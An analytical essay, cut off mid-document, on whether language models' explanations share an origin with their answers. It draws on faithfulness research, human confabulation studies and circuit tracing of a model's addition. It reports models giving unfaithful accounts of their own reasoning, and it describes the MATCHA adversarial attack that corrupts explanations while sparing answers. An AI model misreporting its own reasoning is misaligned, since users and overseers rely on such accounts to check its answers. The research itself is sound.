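# Whether language models' answers and their explanations have different origins

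## Answers, explanations and the hypothesis of separate origins

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Chat assistants run on such models, and users often ask them for reasons as well as answers. A model may solve a problem but justify the solution badly, or give a sound argument and then state a conclusion that contradicts it. One proposed account of this mismatch, the separate-origins hypothesis, is that answer selection (the internal computation that determines which answer a model gives) and the writing of explanations rely on partly different mechanisms, which the model acquired in different ways during training.

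The question matters in practice because people use explanations to check answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026), a position paper on the explanations that models write for their own outputs, cites studies in which readers often found such explanations persuasive even when the model was wrong. If an explanation had a different origin from the answer, it would be poor evidence about why the model answered as it did, even if it were a good argument about the subject.

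### How a transformer writes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers; Qwen3-32B, a model that researchers in this field often use because its weights are public, has 64 of them. At every token position a layer performs two steps. The attention step computes how relevant each earlier position is to the current one and brings in a weighted mixture of information from those positions. The feed-forward step then transforms the vector at the current position without reference to the others. Neither step replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it:

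*h*(next layer) = *h*(this layer) + *attention output* + *feed-forward output*

Researchers call this running vector *h* the residual stream. Since every layer reads from it and adds to it, a partial result from layer 10 can still be there for layer 40 to use.

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a small program picks one token. The program appends that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Each run is called a forward pass, so an answer of forty tokens takes forty passes.

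Information from an early pass can therefore reach a later one by two routes, the printed text and attention. Attention lets later positions read the vectors that the layers computed at earlier positions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the heading "LLMs are Memory-less Functions", which is right in one sense, because the network has no memory separate from the text. But the same text produces the same vectors, and software usually stores them to avoid recomputing them. When a user asks "why did you say that?", the passes that generate the reply can in principle read traces of the computation that produced the answer. Much of the dispute is about whether they do.

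### Reasoning before, explaining after, and explaining the subject

A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Reasoning models produce it automatically and, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes, take it back in as input. The text can therefore help cause the answer, but it doesn't necessarily describe that cause accurately, and the answer may have been determined before the model wrote any reasoning. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes that there is "no specific reason" why the reported chain must accurately reflect the true reasoning process. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) reviews earlier research that found it sometimes does not.

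A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer has been given or settled, so it cannot have helped to produce that answer. It can at best report the cause, and otherwise it reconstructs one. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) argues that models' explanations of their mistakes are better read as a genre of plausible text than as a readout of the process behind the judgment. The researchers had six leading models judge writers' ages, revealed the models' mistakes and collected the explanations they then gave. The explanation attributed the mistake to the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4's explanations were especially self-critical. Of its 114 explanations, 68 contained some form of the word "stereotype", and those that the researchers read applied it to the model's own reasoning. These results are suggestive, but the evidence consists of what the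 models wrote. The researchers did not test whether admitting faulty reasoning changed a model's next judgment in the same session, which they name as the natural follow-up.

An explanation of the subject matter makes no claim about the model. For example, "91 is not prime, because 7 × 13 = 91" is a claim about 91. The two kinds of explanation are easy to confuse because, in English, a "why" question can be about either the grounds for a claim or what caused someone to make it. A user who types "why did you say 91 isn't prime?" will usually get the factors, which justify the claim but don't explain what caused the model to make it. It would be odd to call this reply a false self-report, because it doesn't describe the model. Much of the literature could be clearer about this distinction.

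### Accuracy, explanation quality, faithfulness, grounding

An answer is accurate if it is correct. An explanation is of high quality if its premises are true and support the correct conclusion, regardless of what happened inside the model. Explanation quality differs from what Herrewijnen and colleagues call plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation appears or how well it matches human reasoning. A convincing explanation can have false premises. For example, a layman may miss a false premise in a medical explanation that a doctor would notice.

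Faithfulness is the accuracy of what a model says about its own decision process. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) scores it automatically by inserting a factor into the prompt and recording whether the decision changed (influence) and whether the explanation cites the factor (mention). An explanation counts as faithful if it mentions a factor that had influence or omits one that did not, and as unfaithful otherwise. The test covers only the inserted factor, so an explanation could pass and still be wrong about everything else that affected the decision.

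A report can be faithful by luck. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, therefore add a further condition, grounding, which requires the report to arise from the process it describes. They reserve "introspection" for reports that are both faithful and grounded. In their experiments, most of the models tested could describe their own preferences between products better than chance before any special training. The researchers suspect that the same common sense guided both the choices and the reports, so that the two agreed without the report drawing on the choice. They call a model a "correct confabulator" if its reports are accurate but produced by an ungrounded mechanism. Here and below, confabulation means a plausible account that did not come from access to the real causes.

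A hypothetical example shows how the four notions can differ. Suppose someone asks a model whether 91 is prime, and a stored association between "91" and "not prime" determines its answer, without the model doing any division.

- The model answers "no" and adds "I divided by 7 and got 13". The answer is accurate. The arithmetic is true and supports it, so the explanation is of good quality. As a report on the model it is unfaithful.
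- The model answers "no" and adds "I didn't work it out; 91 is a well-known trap". As a proof this is feeble, yet it is faithful. It is grounded only if the stored association caused the report. If the model would have written the same sentence after really doing the division, because people often write such things about 91, the report is true by luck.
- The model writes "91 = 7 × 13, so yes, it is prime". The premise is true and supports the correct conclusion, and the answer is wrong.

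Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a faithful report can also accompany a wrong answer. If the model had answered "yes" after testing only 2, 3 and 5, "I tested only 2, 3 and 5" would be a faithful account of its mistake. Graders can judge accuracy and quality from the text alone, but to judge faithfulness they need some independent knowledge of what drove the decision, and to judge grounding they need evidence about what drove the report as well.

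### Three strengths of the hypothesis

The claim that answers and explanations "come from different places" can mean three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The output claim says only that answers and explanations differ in quality on the same questions. One can test it by grading both.

The run-time claim is that different components of the network produce a model's answers and its explanations. Every token comes from its own forward pass, and every pass runs through the same weights, so neither fact can settle whether the claim is true. The claim has content only if it concerns which layers, attention heads or directions in the residual stream affect each output. If it is true, an experimenter should be able to disable some components and damage the answers while leaving the explanations largely intact, or the other way round. The claim is also one of degree,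 because answering and explaining both require the model to parse the question.

The training claim is that the signals that shaped how a model selects answers differed from those that shaped how it explains them. For example, an automatic checker might have rewarded correct final results, while the model learned to explain by imitating a collection of human-written explanations.

The output claim does not entail the run-time claim, because one mechanism can do two jobs unequally well, just as a camera with a single lens takes sharp pictures at noon and blurred ones at dusk. The run-time claim does not entail the training claim either, because one training signal can produce many mechanisms. For example, a network trained only to predict the next token still develops specialised parts, some that copy earlier text and others that retrieve facts.

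The inference also fails in the other direction. Two stages of training can adjust the same weights, so different training signals can shape one shared mechanism. And two separate mechanisms can work equally well, leaving no gap in quality between answers and explanations. Grading can support only the output claim. Testing the run-time claim requires interventions inside the model, and testing the training claim requires experiments that vary the training.

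### Two rival accounts

The shared-cause view holds that an answer and its explanation draw on the same internal representations, though the explanation may be incomplete. On this view, a bad explanation is like a poor summary of a real event. The architecture at least permits such sharing, since attention lets later positions read what earlier ones computed. Atkinson and colleagues found that a model trained only to make choices could accurately describe the preferences behind them, and that in such models the choices and descriptions depended on more of the same components. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that models trained on fixed examples to explain their own behaviour can describe it better than those examples do once the behaviour has drifted away from them. It is hard to see how a wholly separate explanation process could keep up with such drift.

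A weaker argument for the shared-cause view is based on model size. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) collected explanations in the form of edits to an input that should flip the model's own prediction, and checked whether the prediction did flip. Each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-percentage-point increase in faithfulness on this measure, after controlling for dataset, model family and prompting strategy. This may mean that larger models are better at identifying what drives their predictions. But their edits also overlapped more with the passages that human annotators regard as decisive, so larger models may simply have better common sense about which words would matter to any competent reader, themselves included. The flip test cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

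The other rival hypothesis requires no special relation between answer and explanation. It holds that both come from one noisy process, next-token prediction, and that one of the two tasks is harder. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite the researcher Advait Sarkar for a version of the single-process claim, in which a model generates its explanations through the same process as its predictions, without information about the prediction process itself. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that describing the steps before giving the solution is "a much harder task than just guessing the solution", given how language models learn.

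Random errors could make a model's explanations score much worse than its answers, even if separate processes don't produce them. Suppose a process gets each step of an explanation right with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that all of a twenty-step explanation is right is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 0.67. The answer, meanwhile, may be a single letter from A to D, which blind guessing gets right a quarter of the time. Random errors can also produce the opposite mismatch, in which a sound argument ends in a wrong answer because of a slip on the last token.

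Noise explains patterned errors less well. If a model adds 36 and 59 by one method but describes the one taught in schools, its error is not random. A defender of the difficulty account can reply that describing one's own computation is so hard that the model falls back on the most common description in its training data. That may well be right, but the defender has then conceded a good deal, because it is still open whether the fallback runs on the components that chose the answer, which is the point at issue in the run-time claim. The difficulty account remains strongest as an objection to using the output claim as evidence for anything more. To answer that objection, an experimenter would have to match answering and explaining for difficulty or examine the model's internal computation.

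### What the human findings contribute

The suspicion that explanations are made up afterwards is older than language models and comes from research on people. The standard reference is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one of its studies, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet no one mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. In another study, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later named a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the target words, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students could recall the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that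 their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions from general theories about what causes what. Their reports are correct when the theory happens to be right, and so only "incidentally" correct, much like those of Atkinson and colleagues' confabulator. The most telling support comes from a less famous experiment, in which the researchers gave 152 students an excerpt from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with certain passages removed for some. The passages made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported, yet 86% of those who had read a description of a messy crib said that it had increased the impact. Students who had read the version without it predicted nearly the same pattern, so the readers' accounts of their own reactions contained little that an outsider could not have guessed.

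Nisbett and Wilson conceded that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also conceded that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, that another factor a person cited may have been a real and more important cause, and that the studies did not show that people could never report accurately. Later reception of the article has been divided. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call its legacy mixed because it was perhaps the most cited work in recent consciousness research, yet no empirical programme was continuing it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who rely on the stocking case have misidentified what introspection is supposed to target. A reply of this kind is possible, since a shopper might know that one pair looked better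 to her but have no idea that its position made it look better.

Split-brain patients provide more dramatic cases. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere, while the right hemisphere receives the left half of the visual field. Experimenters could therefore show an instruction only to the hemisphere that does not control speech, then ask the patient to explain the resulting action. *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes a patient who obeyed a command to stand up and explained, "Oh, I needed to stretch", although the speaking hemisphere had not initiated the action.

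The textbook account is oversimplified. In *Split-Brain*, a joint review by researchers who disagree about how to interpret the findings, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) stress that the separation is not absolute and that patients differ. Patients can report the presence and location of a flash anywhere in the visual field, even in words, and under some conditions the control of action appears unified. Some cases are also very unusual. In *A Divided Mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) describe a patient, P. S., whose right hemisphere could spell out answers with Scrabble letters. It chose "automobile race" as a job, while the left hemisphere said "draftsman". No other split-brain patient had shown so much language in the right hemisphere, and they warned that the case showed what was possible but not necessarily what was normal.

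*Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) likens failures in chains of thought to human biases, but the analogy is not evidence about models. Unlike in a surgically split brain, the computation of an answer in a transformer is connected to the writing that follows, through attention and the residual stream. How much information passes through these connections has to be measured. Models learned to explain from text that people wrote, including rationalisations, so they would produce human-sounding reasons whether or not those reasons drew on the real cause of the answer. Every hypothesis discussed above predicts that models' explanations will resemble people's, so observing the resemblance cannot favour any of them.

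Nisbett and Wilson's experimental design can be applied to language models. They changed one factor, asked people for their reasons, and compared those reasons with the factor's real effect and with an outsider's guess. With a language model, an experimenter can also change the internal state that produced the answer and see whether the explanation changes with it.

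## How often answers and explanations differ in quality

To test the output claim, researchers grade a model's answers and its explanations on the same questions. Each response then falls into one of four groups, as in these invented results for 100 questions:

| | Explanation sound | Explanation unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 50 | 12 | 62 |
| Answer wrong | 8 | 30 | 38 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

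The two grades disagree on 12 + 8 = 20 questions, a mismatch of 20%. Whether that is a lot depends on the totals. If a right answer made a sound explanation no more likely, both would be good on 0.62 × 0.58, or 36%, of the questions and both bad on 0.38 × 0.42, or 16%. They would disagree on the remaining 48%. The phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no measures that is 0 when there is no association and 1 when the two always agree, comes to

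φ = (50 × 30 − 12 × 8) / √(62 × 38 × 58 × 42) ≈ 0.59

So good answers and good explanations go together here much more often than they would by chance. This doesn't show that they have a common source, because differences in question difficulty alone could produce the correlation. Suppose that 60 of the questions are easy and 40 are hard, and that answers and explanations come from two separate processes that don't affect each other. One process gives the right answer to 90% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones. The other writes a sound explanation for 90% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones. On average, both are good on 60 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 49.4 questions, only the answer is right on 12.6, only the explanation is sound on 8.6, and both are bad on 29.4. Each of these figures is within one question of the matching cell in the table.

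A single process could also produce this table. Suppose that one computation finds the solution to 60 of the questions and misses it on 40. When it has found the solution, the model writes the right answer 90% of the time and a sound explanation 90% of the time, with errors in each occurring independently. When it has not, the model still guesses the right answer 20% of the time and produces a sound explanation 10% of the time. These rates give the same expected table. The table therefore rules out two extreme positions, that answers and explanations always succeed or fail together and that they are unrelated, but it cannot distinguish the separate-origins hypothesis from the shared-cause view.

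The table also does not show that explaining is harder than answering. It has 62 right answers and 58 sound explanations, but the difference comes entirely from the 20 mismatched questions. In 12 of these the answer was right and the explanation unsound, and in the other 8 the answer was wrong and the explanation sound. If both kinds of mismatch were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time.

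### Measured rates of mismatch

*Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* reports that a model's answers and reasoning differed in quality in 38% of 480 attempts, three at each of 160 puzzles. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, where each task shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. A separate judge model read only the reasoning and scored how well it captured the concept. The 38% includes both correct grids with flawed reasoning and wrong grids with sound reasoning.

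The 38% mismatch rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the grids and the reasoning traces were each good. If half of each were good, independence would produce a mismatch of 50%, so 38% would indicate a modest link. If 80% of each were good, independence would produce only 32%, so 38% would mean that the two matched in quality less often than chance. Repeated attempts at the same puzzle were also inconsistent 34% of the time, so a fair amount of the mismatch may be noise.

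A much larger experiment found answers and explanations failing together. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 language models 60 graduate-level problems in microeconomics. Each problem had a clean version and a version with a red herring, an irrelevant passage that left the correct answer unchanged. Each version came with and without a request for a complete explanation, and every model answered every version five times. A judge model with access to a worked solution graded the responses. Where the prompt had asked for an explanation, the shares of responses that passed were:

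| Mark | Clean problem | With red herring |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 0.622 | 0.491 |
| Reasoning correct | 0.579 | 0.459 |
| Answer follows from the reasoning (coherence) | 0.859 | 0.846 |
| Explanation given | 0.932 | 0.924 |

The mark for correct reasoning, which corresponds to explanation quality, fell by 12 percentage points, almost as much as accuracy. Coherence does not show this decline because it requires only that the answer follow from whatever the model wrote, so a valid argument from a false premise passes. Akimitsu treats the two losses as a single event, in which the passage diverts the reasoning and the wrong answer follows.

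Even the small gap between accuracy and correct reasoning may come from how Akimitsu marked the responses. About 7% of the responses to clean problems contained no explanation, and Akimitsu counted these as failures of reasoning. Among the responses with an explanation, the share with correct reasoning is 0.579 / 0.932, or about 0.62, the same as the accuracy. The experiment is therefore poor evidence for the output claim. But it doesn't refute the run-time claim, because two separate processes given the same misleading passage could also go wrong together.

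The gap seems to widen on harder problems. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for correct answers that models had reached without a valid derivation, by numerical search, enumeration, guessing or checking a candidate answer. The rate was 2.2% on common problems, 28.3% on olympiad-level problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert-written questions. Depending on the model, such answers made up 8.2% to 44.1% of those that had received credit. The explanations can still be faithful, as when a model tries whole numbers until one fits and writes that it did so. An explanation of that kind is a poor derivation, but it gives no reason to suspect that it has a different origin from the answer.

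### Disturbing one and watching the other

Instead of counting mismatches, an experimenter can try to cause them. When a change impairs one ability and leaves another intact, psychologists call the result a single dissociation. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, built a tool called MATCHA to produce one. The model has to state its answer before it explains, so the explanation is post-hoc by design. MATCHA inserts random tokens into a question, then replaces some of them with tokens that should alter the explanation as much as possible and the answer as little as possible. Formally, it searches for an input that gives a high value of

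*L*(explanation) − *λ* · *L*(answer)

where each *L* measures how far the model's output has moved from what it was on the original question, and *λ* adjusts for the different lengths of text. An attack succeeds if the answer is still right and a judge model marks the explanation as wrong.

These attacks succeeded on 2% to 19% of the questions that a model had originally answered correctly, across five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of mathematical and general-knowledge questions. Another version, which alters the question's numerical representation instead of its words, had success rates of 0% to 33%.

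However, the inserted tokens often damaged the answers too. Averaged over the three question sets, they made the answer wrong in 30% to 50% of cases, depending on the model, and left a right answer with a bad explanation in 4% to 14%. Targeting the explanation also helped only modestly. When Jiang and colleagues compared methods on one model and one set of school mathematics problems, purely random insertions succeeded 10.0% of the time and the full method 14.7%. One of their examples suggests why. They inserted nonsense, including the string "amps-bal", into a question about three children's balloons. The model correctly answered 16, then explained the sum as if "amps-bal" were a fourth child with two balloons, reached 18 and noticed the discrepancy. The explanation is bad, but treating "amps-bal" as a child is a defensible reading of the damaged question.

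The dissociation could also arise because explanations are longer than answers, which gives the disturbance more places to do damage. MATCHA shows that answers can stay intact when explanations do not, at least in small models that answer first, but it can't show that the two use different mechanisms.

In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) varied the explanation they asked for and measured the effect on the answer. Four models classified photographs of flowers, pets, textures and everyday objects from a handful of labelled examples. In the simplest condition, the models gave only a label. In the others, they also gave, in order of increasing formality, a short plain-language justification, a list of visible features, a set of if–then rules, or a derivation in description logic, a formal language for defining categories. Average accuracy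 fell at every step, from 93.8% with no explanation to 90.1% with the formal derivation.

Most of the drop comes from Qwen3 VL 8B, the smallest of the open models, whose accuracy fell from 95.1% to 83.0%. The average for the other three fell only from 93.3% to 92.5%, and one of them, LLaMA 4 Scout, did slightly better with the formal derivation than without it. On the economics exam, a plain request for a complete explanation raised accuracy by about six points. The drop in the image study probably came from an unfamiliar format that one small model handled badly, and explaining in itself probably reduces accuracy little or not at all.

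The image study does contain evidence that answers and explanations are linked. The judge model scored each explanation for whether it named features that distinguish the chosen category from the alternatives, and this score correlated with accuracy in every condition (0.30 to 0.35 in most, 0.21 for the formal derivations). A model that picked out a distinguishing feature tended to classify correctly and to mention that feature. The correlation may be somewhat inflated because the judge saw the photograph and the chosen label, and could have scored an explanation lower for supporting the wrong flower.

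### Good explanations and poor performance

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) covers the opposite pattern, in which a model explains a concept well but cannot apply it. In the best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that the word did not rhyme.

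Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a small set of questions can be enough to expose anyone who has misunderstood. Let *f*\* be the correct interpretation of a concept, a rule that sorts every relevant example into valid or invalid. A set of questions is a "keystone" if any human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on the whole set is *f*\*. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it agrees with *f*\* on the keystone but departs from it elsewhere. The name refers to Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

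In the main experiment, seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models then had to use the concepts they had correctly defined, they failed 40% of the tasks that asked for a new example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. The reported failure rate for classifying examples is 0.55, but this figure is doubled so that random guessing scores 1. The models actually misclassified about 28% of the examples.

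The weak point in Mancoridis and colleagues' argument is the assumption that a person who can define a concept can use it. Students memorise definitions for exams and then fail to apply them, and a person can write a decent haiku without being able to say what one is. The researchers printed examples of failures that they thought no competent person would commit, but they did not give the tasks to people, so there is no human failure rate to compare with the 40%. They also did their own grading of the definitions, and their test of psychological biases relied on 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. To address the worry about definitions, they simulated longer keystones that also required correct classifications, and found that passing these made success on further questions only modestly more likely. This answers part of the objection, but without a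 human comparison it can't show that the pattern is unique to models.

To find out whether the models were consistently mistaken or simply inconsistent, the researchers had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then classify it in a separate query. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. This variation suggests that the inconsistency is not a fixed property of language models, and all the models in the study are now old.

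Potemkin understanding also bears only indirectly on where explanations of answers come from, because a definition of a haiku doesn't explain why the model wrote a particular poem. Defining a haiku is also easier than using the concept, since a model can recall a definition that appears in thousands of books and websites, but using the concept requires counting syllables in new lines.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* makes a similar claim about self-criticism, concluding that the model that most fluently names the bias of stereotyping is "the model most governed by it". That model, DeepSeek V4, often mentioned stereotyping in its explanations but was the least accurate of the six models when it saw the three texts without any context. It matched 23% of them to the right writer, compared with the third expected from guessing, and its average stated confidence was 88%. In 38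 of 42 sessions, it attributed the teenager's formal answer to an adult.

The pattern is less clear in the other models. GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate, at 25%, yet only 2 of its 114 explanations contained a form of the word "stereotype". Claude Fable 5 matched 94% correctly and used the word in 18 of 96. How often a model mentioned stereotypes therefore did not consistently rise or fall with how biased its answers were. DeepSeek V4 also had the most mistakes to explain. And the models had already been told that a teenager wrote the stiff, hedged paragraph, which made explaining the mistake much easier than the original judgement. The study used three texts and had no human comparison, so it illustrates that models can explain a mistake well in hindsight, but little more.

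### Why a double dissociation is not enough

When a condition impairs one task and spares another, which is called a single dissociation, it is always possible that the impaired task was just harder. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which a second condition has the reverse effect. In the classic cases, some patients understand speech but struggle to produce it, while others speak fluently but understand little. If speaking were simply harder than understanding, the second group should not exist.

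The closest thing to a double dissociation between answers and explanations comes from another study of ConceptARC. Accuracy made the models look better than their explanations did when the puzzles were presented as text, but worse when they were presented as images. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, had o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve all 480 puzzles and state the rule behind each one, then classified the rules by hand. With text, the models' answers were about as accurate as people's (77% correct for o3 at its higher effort setting, against 73% for people, who saw images), but their rules captured the intended concept considerably less often than people's did. With images, o3's accuracy at the same setting fell to 6%, but a substantial share of the models' rules were still the intended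 ones.

Neither kind of mismatch requires separate mechanisms for answers and explanations. In the text format, many of the rules that missed the intended concept still described the example grids correctly. In a puzzle about picking the colour in the middle, Claude Sonnet 4 proposed a rule about the least frequent values in the grid, taking the second smallest when there were several. The rule was odd, but it fitted the examples and led to the right grid. It supports the answer and is poor only as an account of what the puzzle's designer had in mind. In the image format, the models often misjudged the size of the grid, and a correct rule applied to a misread picture gives a wrong answer. Beger and colleagues also found that answers, including wrong ones, followed from the stated rules in over 90% of the cases they examined. This makes it unlikely that the rules and the grids have little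 to do with each other.

Noise can also produce a double dissociation. Suppose that 40 models each answer and explain 50 questions, that the true success rate is 60% for both tasks in every model, and that the slips are independent. The difference between a model's two scores then has a standard deviation of

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.098

or about 10 percentage points. By luck alone, about 13 of the 40 models will show a gap larger than that, roughly half of them in favour of answers and half in favour of explanations. A researcher who picks one model from each end has a textbook double dissociation with nothing behind it.

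A gap in quality that came from luck would disappear on new questions. A gap that persists may still arise after a shared process, because one kind of output passes through a bottleneck that the other avoids, as with the misread grids. A reliable double dissociation therefore shows that the routes to the two outputs differ somewhere, but not necessarily at the point where the model settles on its answer, which is what the run-time claim is about.

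### Who grades the explanations

An exact match is usually enough to grade an answer, but explanations need a judge, and most studies use another language model. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested how well such judges work. They took mathematics problems with correct worked solutions and damaged the reasoning while keeping the answer valid, by deleting a premise, shuffling the steps, removing a step, or having a model write a circular argument. Nine reasoning models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but the share of damaged solutions they recognised as flawed ranged from 25.2% for o1 to 83.4% for Claude Fable 5, with GPT 5 at 51.6%. People, tested on easier problems, solved 80.8% and recognised 74.5% of the flawed solutions.

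One circular solution used a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to conclude that the number of trucks in a collection had to be 20. GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with an equation that was not in the solution. Judges often solved the problem themselves and then checked whether the answers agreed. Sun and colleagues confirmed in models with public weights that the answer influenced the verdict. When they replaced the activations from a valid answer with those from an invalid one, a substantial share of the verdicts changed. Some of the failures are more debatable, because people were also close to chance on solutions with a missing step, and how much a missing step matters depends partly on marking policy.

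The same ambiguity appears in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares model judges with expert graders. The models tended to be lenient when a solution used a plausible approach or reached the correct answer. In some cases the judge identified the student's key error and still gave too high a score, so better error detection alone would not have corrected those scores.

Such leniency hides mismatches. If a judge who is swayed by the right answer passes half of the 12 unsound explanations in the invented table, the mismatch falls from 20% to 14% and phi rises from 0.59 to 0.70, although the model has not changed. Random grading errors can add false mismatches. If a model's answers and explanations always matched, a judge who misgraded one explanation in five would still report a mismatch of 20%. The judge in the MATCHA experiments disagreed with human graders about 20% of the time, which is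 a concern because the effect it was measuring is often below 15%.

*Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* hid the final answer from the judge, but this helps only partly, since a judge that can solve the problem can work the answer out. Giving the judge a worked solution is more effective. In the economics exam, a second judge model regraded 2,750 responses and agreed with the first on 97.6% of them, so the marks depended little on which of the two models awarded them, though both could share the same bias.

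The difference in difficulty between answers and explanations is harder to remove. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) graded final choices and reasoning separately, and found that the question format can lead models to right answers with wrong reasoning. On true-or-false questions, models sometimes guessed first and reasoned afterwards. Correct guesses with faulty reasoning made up about 96% of Gemma's flawed responses to false statements. On multiple-choice questions, a model with a slightly wrong calculation could still pick the nearest option. Explanations don't come with options that can make up for an error, and the same inequality affects any comparison between olympiad answers and proofs.

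An experimenter could make a correct guess equally likely on both tasks by having the model choose the best of four explanations, just as it chooses the best of four answers. But the hypothesis is about how models write explanations, and in this test the model wouldn't write one.

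## Inside one model: how it adds two numbers and how it says it did

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to study this question by looking inside the network. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, added 36 and 59 to get 95. They also asked the model how it had done the sum, and its account differed from what they had traced.

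### Features and attribution graphs

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains little. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on methods, describes a way around this. The researchers train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward steps with a much larger set of units, and penalise it for having many units active at once. This penalty tends to make the units specialise, and the researchers call the specialised units features. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which only about a hundred are active at a typical token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, which might all mention Texas or contain numbers ending in 6.

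An attribution graph is a diagram of how the active features affected one another, and finally the output, on one particular prompt. Each arrow has a strength:

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s* → *t*)

Here *a*(*s*) is how active the source feature was, and *w* is the weight of its connection to the target. The values of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. To draw the graph, the researchers choose one output token, work backwards from it and keep the parts that contributed most. This pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph accounts for by about a fifth. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

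The graph is an approximation. Its features do not reproduce the model's activity exactly, so the researchers add error terms that make up the difference without explaining it. They also take the model's attention patterns as given, so a graph can show what information moved between two positions but not why. They therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing or swapping features in the real model.

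### Two routes to 95

In the graph for 36 + 59, two routes run in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers of roughly the right size activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which in turn activates a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" together activate a lookup feature that promotes sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95. Ameisen and colleagues also identify a path of intermediate precision, which this simplified version leaves out.

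The lookup feature is there for a mathematical reason. Suppose a single feature had to detect, in one step, that two digits add up to 5. Its input would be a contribution from the first digit plus a contribution from the second, *u*(*a*) + *v*(*b*), and it would become active above some threshold. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

[*u*(1) + *v*(4)] + [*u*(2) + *v*(3)] = [*u*(1) + *v*(3)] + [*u*(2) + *v*(4)]

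If both totals on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must exceed it too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, which features for particular pairs of digits provide.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the sign of a group of features and letting the model finish its computation. When they reversed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. Reversing those for "ends in 9" gave 91, although by the same reasoning the answer should have been 92, and they warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Disrupting the last-digit route had little effect on the size estimate, and disrupting the size estimate did not affect the last-digit route.

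The lookup feature also works when the text contains no explicit sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model predicted the publication year, 1995, in effect by adding 36 to 1959. When they replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

### The model's account

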